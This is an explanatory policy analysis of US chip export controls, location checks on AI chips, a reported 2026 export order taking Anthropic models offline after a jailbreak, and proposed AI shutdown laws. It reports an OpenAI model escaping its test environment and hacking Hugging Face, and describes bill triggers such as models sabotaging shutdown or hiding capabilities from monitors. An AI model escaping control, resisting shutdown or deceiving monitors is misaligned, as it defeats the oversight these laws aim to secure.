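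If a US company shows controlled technology, such as the detailed design of a chip, to a foreign national in the United States, the regulations treat that as an export to the person's home country. This is called a deemed export.

### Why the power stops at domestic use

Running a GPU inside the United States is not an export, whatever model it runs. Export rules define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so an American can also resell the GPU to another American without a licence, unless the seller knows the buyer plans to send it abroad. Letting a foreign colleague use the machine is not normally a deemed export, because using a chip does not reveal how to make it.

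Export controls also have some effect within the United States. Americans may not assist certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, and in May 2025 BIS warned that this could apply to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese customers. US users can also lose a product when export controls force its supplier to withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But none of this gives BIS a general power to require American owners to install safeguards on their own GPUs.

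Exports of AI chips are easier to regulate than domestic purchases because exporters already need a licence, and BIS can attach conditions to it. Someone who buys a GPU for use in the United States needs no licence. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a budget estimate for the bill to require security checks on exported AI chips, does not count new licence conditions as mandates on business, because exporters already need a licence and the law does not presume that BIS will grant it. That is an accounting rule, not a constitutional one, but the same logic gave EPA power over engine makers, who cannot sell an engine without the agency's certificate.

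### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

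Three months later, Huizenga (2026) offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill. It repeats much of the committee's wording but weakens it in at least two places. A company might be able to comply with either version without any tracking technology, so the Act is not quite the tracking mandate that news reports often call it.

The June text covers chips and computers in the two main AI classifications, a related class of products with encryption, and close equivalents, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and gaming GPUs, although the existing export rules cover some powerful gaming cards, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090. But the Act would apply to shipments to every foreign country, including allies to which exporters can ship without a licence. The Commerce Department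 could ask for different checks depending on the region and company.

The Act calls each acceptable check a "chip security mechanism", a phrase that suggests a circuit, although an inspector with a clipboard would also qualify. The June text lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the department considers reliable;
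- location checks by "ping", meaning timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

The attestations would require a US company to certify that it or its subsidiaries keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could meet this condition much more easily than an exporter that sells servers to a Malaysian firm and has no further involvement with them.

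The June text would give the department 210 days after enactment to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to put them into force. The committee's version would have required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires one only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending little.

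The duty to report also changed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post (Rehman, 2026), quotes the committee's version, which required the final rule to make someone tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. In June, "includes" became "may include", which left the duty to the department's discretion. Under either wording, a chip's failure to respond could be enough to trigger a report. A July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025) had a narrower trigger, requiring a licence holder to report only after obtaining "credible information" about diversion or tampering. The later versions partly offset their broader trigger by allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

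The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or shipping the chips. The Congressional Budget Office treats only this part of the bill as a mandate on private companies, because it applies even to those that need no licence. The office expects compliance to cost little, since the companies should already have the information. It estimates the government's own costs at $12 million through 2031, mainly for ten extra staff, which seems modest if they are to check every large shipment of AI chips in the world.

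### Further functions and the kill-switch clause

The department would have to study possible improvements to the mechanisms within two years of enactment and repeat the study annually for three more years. The study would cover ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, what they cost, whether they slow the chips down and whether they create new security holes. The department could then require the improvements on newly exported chips within another two years, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment.

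The original bill of May 2025 seems to have included two more ambitious subjects for the study, which the marked-up July 2025 draft appears to strike out. One was workload verification, or checking what a chip is computing. The other was methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would presumably have included switching them off. Neither is in the June 2026 text, although its general category of "any other method" to prevent unauthorised use could still cover both.

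Under another clause, nothing in the Act may be construed to direct the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause appears in both the July 2025 draft and the June 2026 text. It also provides that the Act does not oblige the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and does not apply to chips in the United States.

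The clause is weaker than a ban because it only specifies what the Act does not direct officials to do, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other powers under the 2018 law. BIS could therefore argue that its older authority still allows it to require a kill switch as a condition of an export licence. A court might read the clause as a sign that Congress disapproved, but the wording "the Secretary may not require" would have left much less room for argument.

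Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the good practical point that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and a company that knows when an inspector is coming can fix or hide problems beforehand. Rehman also objects that the deadline for basic mechanisms was extended from 180 days to a year. The deadlines are upper limits, though, so the department could act sooner.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in early December. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip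 Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of December 4 the leaders had not released the combined text, so neither chamber had voted on it.

Two other bills would accompany the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Both would mainly limit what companies may sell, whereas the Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips after a lawful sale.

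### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can also use an advanced GPU without importing it, by renting time on one in another country. Such cloud access has long been a gap in export law, because logging in to a foreign server does not move the hardware. The chip stays at its licensed location, so a location check would not detect the remote use.

A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

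On these descriptions, the rule lets BIS regulate chip rental by controlling exports of the hardware. BIS can refuse to let chips go to a data centre because of who the centre's customers will be, without claiming that renting out a chip is itself an export. This is a stronger position than the FCC had with the broadcast flag, when it tried to control televisions after the broadcast that gave it authority had ended. Still, NVIDIA has urged Congress to authorise the remote-access rule by statute, and the AI Overwatch Act would also address remote access, which suggests some doubt about how far existing law extends.

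The rule also burdens honest customers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported safeguards that screen out bad buyers but worried that the rule could vilify an entire region.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

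On November 30, NVIDIA announced that foreign neoclouds must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. It also said it would implement the remote-access rule worldwide and keep sending people to customers' sites to confirm that its products are where they should be. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

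NVIDIA can presumably enforce the requirement by refusing further sales or support. A cloud company that dislikes the tool can buy from another supplier, but it has few equally good alternatives. The requirement doesn't help much against someone who has already bought GPUs through a broker and has no relationship with NVIDIA to lose.

BIS could easily turn a supplier's condition like this into a legal one by requiring Fleet Intelligence in an export licence. Removing the tool would then violate export law as well as a contract. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to install it if that helped customers get their GPUs approved, so some buyers might accept such a condition with little resistance.

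### CSET's assessment of location checks

The most careful public assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. It compares ways of locating a chip by four standards: whether officials can verify the result, how accurate the method is, how secure it is, and whether officials can repeat it.

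The researchers rated ping-based checks and physical inspections highest. They judged pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections in which the owner mails in a chip, and other forms of geolocation. Pings also cost less than physical inspections and scale better. But a ping gives only a chip's rough position, so the researchers would use pings to generate leads and then send an inspector.

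They conclude that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. They also warn that its shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. Some of the bill's supporters claim much more for it. Location verification can be worth having even if many chips still get through, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that every chip is at its recorded location.

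CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, as the Chip Security Act would allow, and deciding on a mandate after a testing period. It also recommends that one body, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, keep track of where each chip is meant to be and check that it is there, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could assume that the next owner was responsible. CSET would also have a third party certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings, to avoid conflicts of interest such as NVIDIA deciding whether to report its own customers.

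### A server that leaves Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, buys an eight-GPU server. The BIS licence names the company's data centre and forbids any transfer without permission. Six months later, a manager sells the server to a broker, who drives it to Singapore and ships it to Shenzhen.

The sale is an in-country transfer and both journeys are reexports, so the broker and the manager have each violated existing export rules before the server reaches China. But BIS would learn of the violations only from an inspection, a tip-off or an alert exporter.

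The Johor company could fool an inspector, particularly if it knew the date of the visit. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites a case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

A ping from a server in Johor would be better at detecting a machine moved to Shenzhen than one moved to Singapore. A signal would take at least about 17 milliseconds to travel from Johor to Shenzhen and back. Singapore is so close to Johor that the extra distance would add less than a millisecond, which ordinary internet traffic would hide. The broker would probably keep the machine offline anyway, in which case its failure to reply would be a clue that it had been moved.

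Fleet Intelligence would also stop reporting if the broker disconnected the server or wiped its software. The remote-access rule targets a different evasion, in which the server stays in Johor and a company in Shenzhen rents it.

| Check | Server moved to Singapore | Server moved to Shenzhen | Server in Johor, rented from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition alone | Not detected without a tip-off or inspection | Not detected without a tip-off or inspection | Not detected without a tip-off or inspection |
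| Periodic audit | Detected at the next visit, unless a dummy fools the inspector | Same | Detected only if the auditor reads customer records |
| Ping | Detected only if the server goes silent | Detected from a late reply or silence | Not detected |
| Fleet Intelligence | Silence is suspicious; a new location might show | Silence is suspicious; a new location should show | Not detected from location |
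| Remote-access rule | Does not address the move | Does not address the move | Licence review may catch it if the company names its customers honestly |

Once officials know that the server is gone, BIS can fine the company, revoke its licence, and bar it and the broker from receiving American goods. US prosecutors can bring charges, and Malaysia can act under its own law, which has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025. NVIDIA can refuse to sell the company anything more, and it is not allowed to service the server if it knows how the machine got to Shenzhen.

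Only China's authorities could stop the server, by seizing it, which seems unlikely. Otherwise it will go on training models until it wears out. If its GPUs had needed an offline licence, the issuer could have refused the next renewal, and they would have slowed or stopped within months. The Chip Security Act would not direct anyone to build this licensing function.

The absence of a kill switch also protects an owner who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the server never left Johor, but damage to an undersea cable forced its replies onto a longer route. BIS might query the company, which would have some time to show an inspector the machine, and the machine would keep running in the meantime. The company could still be harmed later if BIS held the incident against it when it next applied for a licence.

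That refusal would be hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute under which people sue federal agencies, and the June text would extend the exemption to the Chip Security Act. A company could still use whatever appeals BIS offers, or argue that the agency had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it could not ask a judge to decide whether the refusal was reasonable.

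### Industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA was more positive in private. He recalled its representatives responding "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

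Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. As a supporter of the bill, he has reason to remember the conversation favourably. But two and a half weeks after the interview, NVIDIA announced that its own tool would verify the location of customers' GPUs. The announcement makes his account easy to believe, and the claim that location verification is "infeasible" now looks wrong, at least for NVIDIA.

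The "untested" criticism is fairer, because monitoring 100,000 GPUs for operators who mostly want healthy machines is very different from catching smugglers who are trying to deceive the system. Smaller chip designers may also have nothing like Fleet Intelligence ready. The bill partly addresses this concern by accepting audits and attestations. It also lets the department waive requirements that unduly burden American companies' ability to compete, if it gives Congress 30 days' notice first.

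In its public statement against backdoors and kill switches, NVIDIA compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in access for investigators, in which a researcher soon found a flaw. The comparison is a good argument against a remote off-switch but a less persuasive one against the June text, which disclaims kill switches and allows location checks that only report. A reporting channel can also have security flaws, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. An intruder who stole it would learn a great deal but could not use it to turn the chips off.

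The objection would apply again if later studies led to a function that could disable chips, or if BIS imposed one by licence. NVIDIA's position is compatible with the bill only as long as the department does no more than locate chips.

### Beijing's objection

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors and published its statement against kill switches days later. It had a strong commercial reason to be emphatic, because Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy a GPU that the US government could switch off.

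Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to put the three chip bills into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint fits the Chip Security Act less well than the other two bills, which would block sales of chips and restrict chipmaking machines. The Act does not in itself forbid sales to anyone who could already lawfully buy the chips.

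The worry about surveillance has more substance. If a Chinese company lawfully bought an American AI chip, the June text would let the Commerce Department record the chip's location and its user. The American reply is that a buyer who wants a controlled product can either accept a check on where it goes or buy from someone else. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat whom Faisal quotes, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

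That reply holds only if buyers have no good alternative to American chips. The bill's drafters seem to have understood this, because the June text requires an annual assessment of how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. If Chinese chips became good enough, a foreign buyer could avoid the checks by choosing them, and the United States would lose both the sale and its legal authority over the hardware.

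## Government orders to shut down an AI system

Export law gives the Commerce Department little power over Americans who run American chips in the United States. But in June 2026 the department used that law to force two AI models offline worldwide, including in the United States. This is the only real example so far of a US shutdown order against a leading AI model. The order worked because both models were hosted, so the provider could withdraw them without touching any customer's machine.

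### The June 2026 order

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

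Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An order aimed at some users can therefore lead to a complete shutdown if the provider cannot distinguish those users from others.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

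### What the two sides say happened

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable.

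In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that in their first call officials gave no details and only asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

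Anthropic's technical account is more detailed than the government's, and outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But they signed within two days of the order, so they probably had not seen all the government's evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but he did not describe the evaluation's findings, according to S&P Global (2026).

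Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the controls ended by training a new classifier, a program that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic needed officials' agreement to get its models back, so it had good reason to fix even a minor flaw, and the fix does not show that the original flaw was dangerous.

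### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The letter was an is-informed letter, the same tool BIS had used to restrict NVIDIA's chip sales. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

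Neither ground fits the order well. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians. The emerging-technology provision comes with a process of interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required for an is-informed letter. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it does not explain why the emerging-technology process would not apply.

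The larger doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user receives only an answer. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

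The order also restricted foreign nationals inside the United States. That restriction depended on the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a release of technology or source code. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving a foreign national that version in the United States is still not a deemed export.

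Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, and they do reach the user. But this would justify blocking only those answers, not harmless ones such as help with a spreadsheet, for foreign users. To justify a complete ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate controlled answers from harmless ones, which the two sides dispute.

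Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, called that authority "novel and uncertain". The second assessment seems more accurate for ordinary users, although the government has a much stronger case for controlling who can handle the weights.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. The controls ended a week later, and courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again without a court having approved it. According to S&P Global, Kessler suggested to the committee that BIS could restrict other developers' models if those developers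 did not voluntarily share them with the government before release.

Even if the theory is correct, it applies only when the user is foreign, so BIS could not use it to stop an American from running a model on a GPU at home. Export rules also generally do not cover software that its developer has published for anyone to download.

### Other powers the government already has

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from about 2024, takes a deliberately broad view of which laws could help the government license advanced AI. Even so, it concludes that a full licensing system would need an act of Congress. An emergency order to stop particular machines is narrower, but existing laws are poorly suited to that too.

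**The Defense Production Act** lets the president require companies to prioritise certain contracts and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, an official could order a data centre to prioritise other work until no capacity was left for a dangerous model, or allocate new chips only to companies that met safety conditions. Either use would be unprecedented. Officials have not used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators. The Act's main powers are also temporary. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so an order today would depend on a later extension.

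The Defense Production Act would be more useful for finding machines than for stopping them. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act's power to collect information to require AI developers to report on their training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a later president could revive the approach. The Act also lets the government reprioritise contracts, but someone with a single GPU at home usually has no contract to reprioritise.

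**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** (IEEPA) lets the government block or prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once the president has declared an emergency that arises at least substantially abroad. The government could probably stop a Chinese company from using a data centre it owned in Texas, but it could not use the same power against an American's GPU in which there is no foreign interest.

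In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports, on which the government had relied, does not include a power to tax. A shutdown order would have a firmer basis in the text, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. But the ruling weighs against using the Act's general language for something Congress never discussed, and some justices in the majority wanted clear authorisation for powers of great economic importance.

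IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", an exemption that protects the flow of books, films and news across borders. The Harvard essay describes this as a serious obstacle to using IEEPA for model access, and courts have not decided whether model weights qualify. But IEEPA sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the doubt about whether a service can be an export matters less under IEEPA.

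**The Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology supply**, based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), let the department prohibit or set conditions on transactions in technology from companies tied to foreign adversaries such as China and Russia. The rules could apply to Chinese open-weight models or Chinese chips, but they do not cover an NVIDIA GPU running an American model.

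The department has already used these rules once to ban software that Americans had installed on their own computers. In June 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from late September, from updating existing copies. It did not penalise people who kept using the software. The department seems to have preferred to cut off support and let the product become obsolete. This works well for antivirus software, but a downloaded AI model keeps working without updates.

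**Section 706 of the Communications Act**, codified as section 606, appears to be the closest to a direct shutdown power. It lets the president close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation in a national emergency. The memo argues that the definition of "device" might include most computers and servers. But the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and a court would have to read that requirement very broadly to cover a rack of GPUs. A neighbouring provision covers wire communication, but only during a war or threat of war. It might let the president disconnect a data centre, which would stop a hosted model from serving customers but would not stop a machine that needs no connection.

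The Federal Trade Commission has come closer than most agencies to destroying a model, through settlements that required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. However, the agency acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and running a model privately is not one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would create a more direct power. The bill, H.R. 9917, will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

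U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut it down.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

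The bill would cover a company that offers the model to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the model must also have a market price above $100 million. The department could change these definitions by rule every year, but people who use a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes would stay exempt. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that the bill mainly targets model developers and the first companies that build systems on their models. She expects some opposition because the functions are "costly and burdensome" to build, according to *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

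#### What must happen before an order

The department could issue a shutdown order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill defines four kinds of incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
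- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

The past tense is important because the bill's text is narrower than descriptions of it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and one supporter describes a power to act on a credible risk. The text mentions credible risk only when it describes the capabilities companies might have to build, not when it authorises an order.

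The bill would therefore probably not have authorised the June order, although its sponsors cite that episode as a problem the bill would address. Amazon's researchers deliberately bypassed Fable's safeguards. Nobody died, and there is no suggestion that the model hid anything or resisted a shutdown. Officials who feared that a jailbreak might soon lead to an attack would still have had to use export law.

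The sponsors' other example is an OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This example fits much better, but OpenAI could argue that the incident arose during structured testing. The government would presumably answer that the test ended when the model reached another company's systems. The text should settle this, since a model may well be most likely to escape during testing.

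The definition of loss of control may also be too broad. It lists subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights only as examples. An AI agent that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood its instructions might technically be pursuing an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over a wrong booking, but it leaves the department a lot of discretion in cases that fall between that and subverting a monitor.

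#### How a company could challenge it

The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the weights and usage records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would audit the company's compliance and report the incident to Congress.

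Under the bill, the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. Failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so the model could stay offline during the dispute unless a court intervened. Whether due process allows such an order before a hearing depends partly on how urgent the danger is.

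The review provisions cover only the company that receives the order. A hospital that depended on the model would get notice where practicable, but would have no right under the bill to ask for reconsideration. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. If an order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless the department renewed it, officials would be under more pressure to justify a long shutdown.

A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the $20 million maximum would be nearly 15 times that amount. The largest developers could afford to resist for longer, but the department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order against them.

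### Three bills to block dangerous models

Several members of Congress want a regulator that could act before an incident. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, centred on independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

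The three main proposals as of December 4 would also let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, while the Kill Switch Act would rely on Homeland Security. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | When the government could act | What it could do |
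|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | When it considers a model dangerous | Block the model, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Before release | Withhold the approval that an advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | During development and afterwards | Block dangerous models, place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow |

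Of these, the MONITOR Act would shift the burden furthest. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to make a finding and issue an order, but an approval requirement would let them keep a model off the market by doing nothing, much as the issuer of an offline licence could stop a chip. That is hard on a developer whose application is delayed, but it has an advantage for open-weight models, which are best stopped before anyone has downloaded them.

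The revised FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. It would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding safety standards, so developers would have less guidance beforehand and courts would have fewer criteria for reviewing a decision. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would be little help in an emergency in 2027.

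All these bills are directed mainly at companies that develop or supply models. None is designed to give the government power to switch off a GPU in someone's house.

### Shutdown powers in the European Union and Britain

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. If a provider ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

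The Commission can use the power where necessary and appropriate, even if no one has died and no model has resisted shutdown. It can also require safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before making a request, it can open a structured dialogue in which the provider may offer commitments. Providers generally have at least ten working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. Anthropic had less protection in June, when officials reportedly gave it 90 minutes.

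National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, meaning products built on models. If a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, they can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines recall to include disabling the system's use. A provider can disable access to a hosted product itself, but for a product on a customer's own server, it would need the customer's cooperation or some remote control it had kept.

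Britain has no AI law of this kind. Its government prefers to agree international principles before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer to giving ministers power over hardware. It would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. Because this power is meant for threats to networks and information systems, it could plausibly cover a model that was attacking other computers, but not every model that ministers considered dangerous.

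The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an older British law, is more drastic. It lets ministers make emergency regulations that allow the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. No minister has used these powers against a data centre. Unlike most of the American powers, they do not depend on an export, a foreign owner or a commercial provider, so they could in principle apply to a privately owned computer in someone's home.

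### Whether the government should have a standing power

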